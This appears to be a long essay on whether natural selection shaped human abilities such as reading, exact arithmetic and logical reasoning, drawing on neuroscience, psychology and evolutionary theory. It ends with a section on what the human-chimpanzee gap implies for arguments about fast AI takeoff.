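The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that people learn to read by reusing visual cortex that evolved for recognising things such as objects and faces. They called this *neuronal recycling*. In their account, people can learn a cultural invention only if some area of the brain already does a similar enough task and is still flexible enough to change. For reading, this is the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. In people who can read, it responds more strongly to words than to other images. It lies in much the same place whatever script they use, and damage to it impairs their reading.

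Several older properties of this part of the brain suit letters. Its neurons respond to a shape in much the same way whether it is large or small, so a reader need not relearn the letter E for every size of type. They are also sensitive to the junctions where lines meet, such as the T that appears where one object's edge passes behind another's. Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014), in *A cultural side effect*, note that writing systems around the world seem to use the same kinds of junction. Part of the fit may therefore exist because the people who developed scripts kept the shapes that were easiest to see. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, add that the area receives fine detail from the centre of gaze, and that its connections to language areas exist before a child can read.

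Monkeys have some of the same machinery. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports recordings from neurons in macaques that had never learned about letters, made while the animals looked at English words and at strings of letters that were not words. A weighted sum of the neurons' responses separated the words from the other strings about as well as trained baboons can, and with similar mistakes. Recognizing English spelling gave the monkeys' ancestors no advantage, so this information was available in the visual cortex as a by-product.

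### Why children confuse b and d

The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing, because a tiger is as dangerous facing left as facing right. This spares an animal from learning every object twice. A child who has learned to see this way will take b and d for one shape seen from two sides.

*Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* (Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on how long children keep treating mirrored letters as the same. Researchers briefly flashed a string of letters before a word and measured how quickly children recognised the word. In the second to fourth grades, "aldum" helped children recognise ALBUM as much as "album" did. "Alqum", in which the b is rotated instead of mirrored, did not help in the same way. Children began to distinguish mirrored letters automatically in the fifth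 grade, and did so for all the letters tested by the end of the sixth. Dyslexic college students still confuse mirrored letters to some extent.

Growing up does not by itself stop people from confusing mirror images. Kolinsky and Fernandes showed pairs of mirror images to adults who had never had the chance to learn to read, and these adults correctly called the two pictures different only 64.8 per cent of the time. The same adults found rotated pictures much easier. People who learn to read as adults do far better with mirror images, so the improvement comes from literacy, not age. Pegado, Nakamura and Hannagan (2014), in *How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system?*, draw attention to handwriting, which links the sight of each letter to a different hand movement.

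Losing the habit has a small disadvantage. In another test, Kolinsky and Fernandes asked people whether two pictures showed the same object, regardless of which way it faced. Literate adults took 13 to 34 milliseconds longer to say "same" when one picture was a mirror image, while illiterate adults took no longer. The literate adults were still faster overall, though they were probably also more used to tests.

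Michael Corballis, in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, suggests that the confusion of mirrored letters also follows from having a brain with two similar halves. That would make it partly a general limit, though one that most children overcome with a few years of practice. The better explanation is that treating mirror images as the same, which saved people from having to learn each side of a tiger separately, became a source of error when they invented an alphabet with mirrored letters.

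### Does reading displace anything?

If reading takes over cortex that used to do something else, readers might become worse at the older task. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, looked for this by scanning 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned at school. The word area responded more strongly to letters in better readers, and reading performance accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in this response. Adults who had learned late showed nearly all the same changes as those who had learned at school. Reading also changed how people processed speech, with a region that handles speech sounds responding about twice as strongly in literate people as in illiterate ones.

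The word area responded slightly less to faces in readers than in people who could not read. Across all 63 people the trend was not statistically significant. It was clear only in narrower comparisons, such as between the ten illiterate adults and eleven readers from similar social backgrounds. The spot that responded most to faces was unaffected, and the response weakened only in the cortex around it.

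Later studies of adults have found no loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people in northern India with very different levels of literacy. *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2019) reports that the study included more than ninety people and that the areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* tested 97 adults from the same social background and found that better readers were also better at recognising objects, even after adjusting for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read makes vision worse, although people who learn to read may differ from those who do not in unmeasured ways.

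Following the same children over time avoids that problem. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, beginning before they could read. Within the first months of school, a response to words appeared in areas that had earlier responded weakly to tools and not to faces. Those areas kept their weak response to tools. The researchers therefore revised the recycling hypothesis, and now think that reading recruits cortex that has not yet specialised much and does not take over areas that have.

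Hands and legs may be an exception. Stanford University (2021) describes a study that followed about thirty children for one to five years. The volume of cortex that responded most to words was twice as large in teenagers as in five- to nine-year-olds, and the volume that responded most to limbs was half as large. Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, found the same loss when they compared 21 children with 20 adults. But they point out that young children look at hands a lot, whereas literate adults look at text, so the limb area may shrink because people use it less, rather than because the brain reuses it for words.

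Only a randomised experiment can separate the effect of learning to read from everything else that happens at school. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned 48 five-year-olds to a two-week summer camp that taught either letters or spoken language. Thirty hours of teaching changed how the future word area responded to words compared with cars. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words rose more also tended to have a larger rise in their response to faces, which is not the trade-off that recycling predicts. However, two weeks is very short, and the children did not yet have a specialised response to words when the camp ended.

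Researchers also dispute what the area does. Price and Devlin (2011) argue in *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading* that it helps people see objects as well as words, by combining visual input with predictions from experience. Ghuman and colleagues think reading develops there because the area already lay on routes from vision to language, which people used for naming things and watching lips. None of these accounts implies that the area evolved for reading, so the case for calling reading a by-product does not depend on which is right.

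It is harder to show that reading is a *poor* by-product. Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, which is faster than most people talk. They need years of teaching to get there, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of people have dyslexia, which there has been little time or selection pressure to remove. But for most people, practice and a well-chosen alphabet have made up for much of the lack of selection for reading.

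### The sense of number

Exact arithmetic is a better example of an ability we value but are bad at. People share with many animals a much older ability to judge roughly how many things they can see. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-old babies could tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Success depends on the ratio between the two numbers, not their difference, so 80 and 82 are much harder to tell apart than 8 and 10.

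Psychologists describe the precision of this number sense by the *Weber fraction*, $w$. In the usual model, a group of $n$ objects gives an impression of number that varies from one occasion to the next, with an average of $n$ and a standard deviation of $wn$. The chance of correctly choosing the larger of two groups is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average. Suppose that $w$ is 0.12 and the groups are 10 and 12. The bottom of the fraction is 0.12 × √244, or about 1.87, and 2 divided by 1.87 is 1.07. About 86 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, so a person will choose correctly about 86 per cent of the time.

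Pierre Pica and colleagues estimated in 2004 that $w$ was about 0.12 for a group of French speakers and 0.17 for the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers above about five. The formula gives these success rates:

| Groups compared | $w$ = 0.12 | $w$ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 and 12 | 86% | 77% |
| 100 and 120 | 86% | 77% |
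| 20 and 21 | 61% | 58% |

The Mundurukú could compare and add large quantities approximately, almost as well as the French. They did much worse at exact subtraction once the numbers went above four or five. So people seem to have an approximate sense of number without schooling, but seem to need number words or something like them to do exact arithmetic with larger numbers.

Approximate answers make sense for a forager. Someone who chooses at a glance between heaps of 10 and 12 berries will take the smaller heap 14 per cent of the time and lose two berries each time, an average loss of 0.28 berries. Counting all 22 berries would prevent this loss but take several seconds, which is hardly worth it. The number sense is least reliable when the two amounts are close, which is also when a mistake matters least. Accounting, however, requires more accuracy than a total that is probably within 12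 per cent.

Some researchers have extended neuronal recycling to arithmetic. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* describes their view that people adapt inherited circuits for approximate quantity to support exact calculation with symbols. Adults show a trace of the older system when they compare written digits. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found in 1967 that adults take longer to pick the larger digit from 8 and 9 than from 2 and 9, although the digits are equally easy to read. The approximate number sense may itself be partly a by-product of vision, since similar representations of number appear in artificial neural networks trained only on other visual tasks.

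That trace does not show that people calculate with the number sense. In 2017 Michael Schneider and colleagues combined studies of more than 17,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between how precisely people compare groups of dots and how skilled they are at mathematics, so this precision is associated with only about 6 per cent of the variation in mathematical skill. Exact arithmetic seems to rely more on remembering facts and following procedures, though neither is well suited to arithmetic.

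When adults get 7 × 8 wrong, they usually give the answer to another problem in the multiplication table, such as 48 or 63. Dehaene's explanation is that human memory stores things by association, so a glimpse of a striped flank brings to mind what a person knows about tigers. Association is very useful when similar things call for similar responses, but it gets in the way when a child has to learn dozens of facts made from the same ten digits and keep them separate.

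Errors also accumulate in long calculations. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes seventeen steps by the count given earlier. If a person gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, the whole answer will be right only about 71 per cent of the time ($0.98^{17}$). Any noisy device that works step by step has this problem unless it checks for errors.

Still, ordinary people calculate far below the limits of their own brains. Children in Japan and elsewhere learn to calculate by picturing an abacus and moving its beads in their minds. The best of them can add fifteen three-digit numbers that flash on a screen in less than two seconds altogether. Their brains are ordinary, but they practice a great deal and use visual imagery instead of verbal memory. Poor tuning therefore explains slow arithmetic better than a fixed limit on what neurons can do.

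### Why hard things feel easy

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on some intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child. Moravec reasoned that selection had refined seeing and moving for so long that people do them without effort or awareness of the work involved, which led engineers to underestimate their difficulty. Abstract thought, in Moravec's view, is a recent ability that people exercise slowly and consciously, and it seems profound because they find it hard.

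This observation, often called Moravec's paradox, explains why our sense of difficulty is a bad guide to what is difficult for machines. Practice also makes things feel easy, so the paradox is not a law. A fluent reader cannot look at a word without reading it, although reading is about as recent as arithmetic. The examples are also selective. Proving new theorems was hard for both people and computers for decades. Engineers struggled with vision mainly while they tried to write the rules by hand, and neural networks trained on millions of pictures now recognise faces and objects very well.

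Jacobs's *How good are humans at mathematics?* applies the same thinking to proof. Finding a formal proof means searching through moves with exact rules, as in chess, so it suits computers well. Jacobs predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do mathematics better than people, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. But the essay gives no data on how strong past selection was, so its premise that natural selection did not tune us for mathematics is no more secure than the second step of the argument.

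### Four cards and a rule

The best-known test of human logic is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the following rule is true? *If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.*

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled the results of 128 people in 1970, 46 per cent had made the choice equivalent to E and 4, 33 per cent had chosen only E, and five people, or 4 per cent, were right.

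People do much better with some other rules of the same form. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were. About 73 per cent of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the abstract version.

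The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people are good at this because natural selection produced a mechanism for detecting cheaters. Exchanging favours is worthwhile only if people can spot those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, Cosmides invented a tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Cassava was a scarce aphrodisiac and only married men had tattoos. About three quarters of students looked for untattooed men who ate cassava. When the same rule only described who ate what, about a fifth chose the corresponding cards. Cosmides also reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". Most students still looked for the cheaters, untattooed men eating cassava, although these men do not break the reversed rule.

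Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already offered a broader explanation, that people learn general ways of reasoning about permission and obligation (*deontic* reasoning). They gave people an abstract rule that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61 per cent answered correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people also did well with safety rules, such as wearing rubber gloves to clean up spilt blood, even though breaking such a rule cheats nobody.

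Cosmides and her colleagues replied that selection might have produced a separate mechanism for avoiding danger. In 2002 they reported on a patient with brain damage, R. M., who solved 70 per cent of problems about precautions but only 39 per cent of problems about social exchange. The gap is hard to explain if one general skill handles both, but the evidence comes from a single patient with extensive damage.

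Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the puzzle mostly tests how people understand language. In their view, people turn over the cards that seem relevant, and a rule about beer immediately brings an under-age drinker to mind. They therefore tried to make the crucial case just as noticeable in stories that involved no duty or cheating. In one story, a faulty machine had been printing cards with a 6 on the front and the wrong letter on the back, and an engineer claimed to have repaired it. More than half of the participants chose the right cards, even though the rule was only about letters and numbers.

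This result is a serious problem for the view that people need a cheater-detector to solve the puzzle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also pointed out that in the beer problem people take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, while in Wason's original they have to find out whether the rule is true. The two success rates therefore do not measure the same skill. A cheater-detector may still exist, but the card experiments alone do not establish it.

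### When the wrong card is a good choice

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing E and 4 is sensible if people treat the puzzle like an ordinary investigation. Suppose you suspect that a certain mushroom makes everyone who eats it ill. One person in ten ate it, and two in ten are ill. You think there is an even chance that you are right; otherwise, the mushroom has nothing to do with the illness.

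If you ask an ill person what they ate, the chance that they mention the mushroom is one half if the mushroom causes the illness and one tenth if it doesn't. For a healthy person, the chances are zero and one tenth. The ill person's answer therefore tells you more on average. Information theory measures this expected gain in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

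| Person you ask | Card in Wason's puzzle | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Ate the mushroom | E | 0.61 bits |
| Is ill | 4 | 0.15 bits |
| Is healthy | 7 | 0.05 bits |
| Did not eat it | K | 0.01 bits |

This order matches people's order of preference for Wason's cards. On this account, the usual mistake is a good habit in a world where most things people wonder about are fairly rare. It is still a mistake in the puzzle, which concerns only the four cards on the table, and vowels and even numbers are not especially rare. More generally, a theorist who gives a resource-rational explanation can make many errors look reasonable by choosing the assumptions, including how heavily to weigh time and effort. Oaksford and Chater's account at least makes the testable prediction that people should turn over the 7 more often when vowels and even numbers are common.

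Mathematical training helps less than one might expect. When Matthew Inglis and Adrian Simpson gave the puzzle to university mathematicians in 2004, fewer than half solved it, though they did much better than history students. Evidently, even mathematicians do not always apply formal logic to statements containing "if".

### Reasoning for the sake of argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning, meaning finding and weighing reasons, evolved mainly for arguing with others. People who can give good reasons persuade others, and people who can judge reasons avoid being misled. If they are right, selection would have favoured winning arguments over reaching the truth alone, and careful solitary logic would lie outside the tasks reasoning evolved for. This would explain why people so readily find support for what they already believe, which helps them argue a case but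 makes it harder to judge one fairly.

The theory predicts that people reason better in groups, where others will attack their bad arguments. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with Wason's puzzle. Only 9 per cent of students working alone solved it, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. If each member had a 9 per cent chance of solving it, only about 40 per cent of groups would contain anyone who could, so having more people explains only part of the groups' advantage.

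In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, asked people to justify their answers to simple logical problems. They later showed people one of their own arguments as if it were another participant's. Of those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. So people can detect weak reasoning but seem not to try very hard when it is their own. Mercier and Sperber think this saves effort, because in a conversation people can offer the first reason that comes to mind and improve it only if somebody objects, instead of anticipating every objection.

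The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that reasoning is for thinking as well as arguing, because people also use it to imagine and plan for the future. Louis Liebenberg, who studied hunters in the Kalahari, describes trackers who infer from faint prints where an animal has gone and revise their guesses as they find more signs. To find food, hunters need these guesses to be accurate, not just persuasive. People also judge others' arguments less fairly than the theory seems to require. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side thought the study supporting its own view was better.

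Success in groups does not settle whether reasoning evolved for argument either. Discussion would help even if reasoning had evolved for planning hunts, since other people notice mistakes and the correct answer to Wason's puzzle is easy to explain. The experiments support the claim that people reason better when someone disagrees with them, but they are much weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved.

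## Was general intelligence itself selected for?

Exact arithmetic and formal logic are recent, but people learn them using much older abilities, such as noticing patterns, working out causes and learning from others. If natural selection strongly favoured a general ability to solve new problems, it also improved much of what mathematicians and scientists rely on. The second step of the argument, that many of the abilities we value had little effect on reproduction, would then be true only of the abilities that this selection did not improve.

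### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace began to doubt in 1869 that selection could have built the human brain. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Evolution of Mind*, he asked how the brain had developed "so far beyond the needs of its possessor". He set out his full case a year later in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He took skull measurements from collectors of the time, some of whom used them to rank races, and he shared many of their prejudices. By these figures, the brains of the people he called savages averaged about five sixths the size of Europeans' brains, and apes' brains were about a third the size. Yet Wallace guessed that a good mathematician surpassed people who counted only to three or five by more than a thousand to one. He thought a brain "slightly larger than that of the gorilla" would have been enough for them.

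Wallace explained the surplus by suggesting that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution, much as farmers had guided the evolution of the Guernsey cow. In effect, he proposed that this intelligence had selected humans by a criterion other than reproductive success.

Darwin was dismayed by the 1869 article. Before seeing it, he had written to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not murdered "your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading it, he wrote to him on 14 April, "I differ grievously from you". He replied publicly in *The Descent of Man* (1871), noting that people in every known society made weapons, tools and traps, and used fire to make tough roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. Darwin attributed these inventions to "observation, memory, curiosity, imagination, and reason", so he thought the brain Wallace considered idle was in constant use.

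Darwin had the stronger argument, because Wallace's puzzle depends on a low opinion of what hunting and gathering require. But building a canoe does not require geometry, so Darwin's reply does not explain mathematical ability. An anonymous reviewer suggested in *Man and Natural Selection* (1871) that surplus ability is common in nature, since tamed animals can learn many things they never do in the wild. In a more recent example, macaques were found to have visual neurons that can distinguish English words from other strings of letters.

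### Outwitting plants and animals

Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) develops Darwin's answer using a 1987 proposal by John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. These defences change only over many generations, whereas a hunter can think of a new trap in an afternoon. People therefore gained a great advantage by reasoning about cause and effect and working together, and selection favoured the abilities this required.

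The Yanomamö of the Amazon, for example, smoke armadillos out of burrows several feet underground. They find an occupied burrow by the insects that gather over its entrance, burn old termite nests there because they smoke heavily, and seal the other holes. On one hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described, the men had dug several times and found nothing. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it deep into the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. He then laid the vine along the surface to confirm the distance, and the next hole they dug reached the armadillo.

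Among hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they bring home until they are about 18, and their hunting peaks at 32. Pinker takes this as evidence that hunting depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire. It probably does, but a boy could learn it by copying his uncles instead of reasoning for himself, so we can't tell from these figures which ability selection favoured.

Pinker also predicts that genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour will show signs of past selection. His examples include FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech and grammar. Geneticists had inferred from the variation around it that the human version spread recently because selection favoured it. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of this recent spread in a larger and more diverse sample, although selection could have favoured the human version earlier.

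To explain how hunters' minds can do science, Pinker points to the way people talk about abstract things as if they were objects in space. People say that an inheritance goes to Fred or a traffic light goes from green to red, just as they say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul. Children do this in phrases they cannot have memorised from adults. One asked to have some reading "behind the dinner", meaning after it. The habit is useful because inferences about space often hold for abstract things too. If a parcel has gone from Paris to Istanbul, it is no longer in Paris, and if a house has gone from Michael to Lisa, Michael no longer owns it. In the same way, people can extend reasoning about pushes and pulls to other kinds of cause.

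If Pinker is right, science extends an ability that selection had already tuned, and only its formal parts are by-products. He stresses that people do not learn these parts easily. Without instruction, they count "one, two, many", and their ideas about physics resemble the medieval theory that a moving object carries a store of force.

### Learning from others

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at causal reasoning, but doubt that anyone is clever enough to survive by it alone. In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, but Franklin's crews, who had two years to learn how to survive there, all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from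 the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

Franklin's men are an imperfect test, because more than a hundred of them, many sick, had to find food in an area where the Inuit lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and for about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Boyd and colleagues report that the group remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them until visitors from Baffin Island arrived.

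Learning from others does not automatically make a population better adapted. Suppose that a good technique is worth 10, but the time and risk of working it out reduce the gain to 6. Someone who copies a neighbour avoids that time and risk, but the neighbour's technique may be out of date. This becomes more likely as copying spreads, because fewer people are checking what works now. Copiers do better until their techniques are right only 60 per cent of the time. At that point they also gain 6 on average, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

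Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying helped our ancestors adapt because they copied selectively. People could solve easy problems themselves, copy the most successful neighbours when a problem was hard, and add small improvements to what they had learned. In 1824 the Greenland hunter Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, hoping to keep it straight while he aimed a gun. The plate worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where the plates worked. The improvement was an accident, but Reimer had started with a problem and an idea about its cause, so the story also fits Pinker's account.

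If most problems were too hard for one person to solve, selection would have favoured people who copied techniques faithfully without knowing why they worked. Children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish, which protects them from poisoning, but they give quite different reasons for doing so.

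In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated how such learning could enlarge brains. Their simulated animals survive better if they have more useful knowledge, but knowledge requires a larger brain, which itself makes survival harder. The animals can discover things themselves or learn from others. Under a narrow range of conditions, knowledge accumulates over the generations and favours larger brains, which can then hold still more knowledge. This feedback requires accurate copying, and brains shrink again if accuracy falls.

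If this is how human brains grew, selection tuned people mainly to choose good teachers, copy them and remember what they learned. More of our ability to do science would then be a by-product, because a scientist has to question respected people and ask why their methods work. However, the simulation does not show that reasoning was unimportant, because its animals can also gain knowledge by working things out.

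### Living in groups

According to the social brain hypothesis, large groups favoured large brains because their members had to keep track of friends, rivals and alliances. The psychologist Robin Dunbar supported the hypothesis by showing that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared a larger sample of more than 140 species (Kwon, *Study: Diet Contributes to Brain Size*) and found that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, after adjustment for body size and relatedness between species.

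Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, objects that such studies test what limits brain size, not what selects for it. He thinks predators made large groups worthwhile, large groups required larger brains, and only species that ate more fruit could fuel those brains. The distinction is sound, since an animal may need fruit to fuel a brain that it uses mainly to deal with its companions. His evidence for his own account is weaker, because it is also correlational and comes from 31 pairs of primates that he sorted into clusters without formally testing how many clusters to use.

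Octopuses have large brains and mostly live alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish after registering their predictions. Brains were larger in species that lived in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, but not in more social species. Muthukrishna's model had unexpectedly predicted that animals could evolve large brains this way, by learning on their own.

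Results for other animals conflict. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones, but *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) found the opposite within species of wild fish. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) found no clear difference in how well macaques from relaxed and strict societies understand other minds. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, mostly of mammals and birds, that found a positive link between social life and cognition overall. Social life may well have favoured some mental abilities, but given these studies, it is unlikely to be the only cause of large brains.

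Comparisons between species also cannot easily show why human brains grew. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) addressed this question by modelling the energy that brains use. According to ZME Science, the model produced human-sized brains when 60 per cent of the challenges people faced were ecological, 30 per cent involved cooperation and 10 per cent involved competition between groups. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* discusses a later model in which a difficult environment and accumulating culture enlarge the brain, while cooperation and competition do not.

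In that later model, large brains are a by-product of selection for more ovarian follicles. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) found no direct selection for brain size in the model, and the Konrad Lorenz Institute (KLI) adds that there was none for cognitive abilities either. Direct selection here means a trait's effect on fitness with all other traits held fixed, as in Lande's equation. An ability that helped people reproduce only by helping them find the energy to grow other tissues would therefore count as having no direct selection. So intelligence could have been useful to our ancestors without being directly selected for.

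If selection mainly favoured social skill, then people are tuned for understanding and influencing one another, as the argumentative theory of reasoning also implies. Reasoning about stars, chemicals or numbers would mostly be a by-product.

### Changing conditions and specialised programs

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a more general reason to expect broad intelligence in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. His environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. Suppose that grubs live under bark in half of all years and in soil in the other half, and that an animal gains 10 units by looking in the right place. An animal that always digs in the soil gains 5 on average. One that follows a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time gains 8, or 7 if the extra brain tissue uses up 1,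 so flexibility is better. If grubs are in the soil in 90 per cent of years, always digging gains 9 and is better than following the cue. Always digging is also better if the cue is no more accurate than chance.

Mery and Kawecki created such conditions for their flies by switching which fruit was bitter in every generation, and the flies evolved to be better learners. Human ancestors also faced varied conditions, but their spread from Africa to the Arctic came too late to explain the size of their brains. It happened within the last 60,000 years, after brains had reached roughly their present size.

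Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, denies that general intelligence is a single thing that a mind can have more or less of. His "iron law" is that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Treating mirror images as the same, for instance, helps people recognise a tiger but leads children to confuse b and d. Evolution produced broadly capable minds by combining many specialised programs that cover some of one another's blind spots. Tooby accepts that people can improvise solutions to new problems, but attributes this to the combination, not to a master program.

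The law is too strong as stated. If every conceivable problem were equally likely, any assumption that helped with some problems would hurt performance on others. But real problems have a lot in common, so a program that exploits a widespread regularity can help with many of them at once. Tooby also concluded that AI researchers would find no master algorithm for general intelligence. Since then, developers have used much the same training procedure to produce neural networks that can each translate, write software and prove theorems.

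Tooby's other conclusion better supports the argument that natural selection did not tune minds for the abilities we value. He argues that evolution kept only programs that guided behaviour in ways that left descendants, "a tiny and special subset" of all possible programs. Engineers may therefore find useful ways of thinking that never evolved, even if the programs evolution kept work very well.

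### A graded version of step 2

Causal reasoning, copying and social skill probably evolved together. A hunter with a good idea gains more from it if he can teach it to allies, and they gain more from listening if his ideas are good. Still, it matters which ability selection favoured most, so the table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of how strongly selection would have favoured each one.

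| Ability | If causal reasoning mattered most | If learning from others mattered most | If social skill mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and moving | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Understanding other people's intentions | Moderately | Strongly | Strongly |
| Working out hidden causes from clues | Strongly | Moderately | Weakly |
| Testing explanations that everyone accepts | Moderately | Weakly | Weakly |
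| Exact calculation and formal proof | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |

Step 2 holds for calculation and proof, whichever account is right, and is false for seeing and moving. Whether it holds for much of empirical science depends on a dispute that the evidence has not settled. The best argument that selection acted to some extent on causal reasoning is that every known foraging society depends on tracking, traps and tools, which somebody had to invent or improve. The Polar Inuit show that this ability had limits even when people badly needed it.

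Strong selection for an ability doesn't guarantee that it came close to its best, either. The human brain tripled in size over about four million years, far less time than selection had to work on vision, and a larger brain required more food and made birth more dangerous. Human reasoning could have stopped improving well short of the best attainable because the next improvement would have harmed survival and reproduction more than it helped.

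Most of the abilities we value also combine parts that selection favoured to very different degrees, and the weakest part can limit the whole ability. A mathematician may find a promising idea by analogy, using habits of thought that served hunters well, and then make a mistake when checking it. In the earlier seventeen-step multiplication, improving the accuracy of each step from 98 to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance of a right answer from 71 to about 98 per cent, without any improvement in insight.

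## Chimpanzees, humans and sudden progress

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Early humans made sharp-edged stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago, and people now build nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees do not seem to make even sharp-edged stone tools unless people teach them. The University of Tübingen's *Chimpanzees have not entered the stone age* describes an experiment in which researchers gave untrained chimpanzees a stone core, hammer stones and two sealed containers of food. The chimpanzees could see the food but needed a sharp edge to get at it, and none made one.

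Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Some AI forecasters conclude that intelligence can increase suddenly once a mind crosses some threshold, so AI systems might also progress quickly from modest ability to far more than ours. They call this a fast takeoff. The best-known reply, Christiano's, depends on what natural selection favoured in chimpanzees.

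Christiano defined the dispute in terms of economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19 per cent. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than anything in economic history.

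### A small change with large effects

Yudkowsky made the case for a sudden jump in a written exchange about Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding genes, and there was no time to add separate sets for metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for all three. Yudkowsky concludes that some possible designs for a mind would become far more capable with a small change. If evolution came across such a design, AI developers might too.

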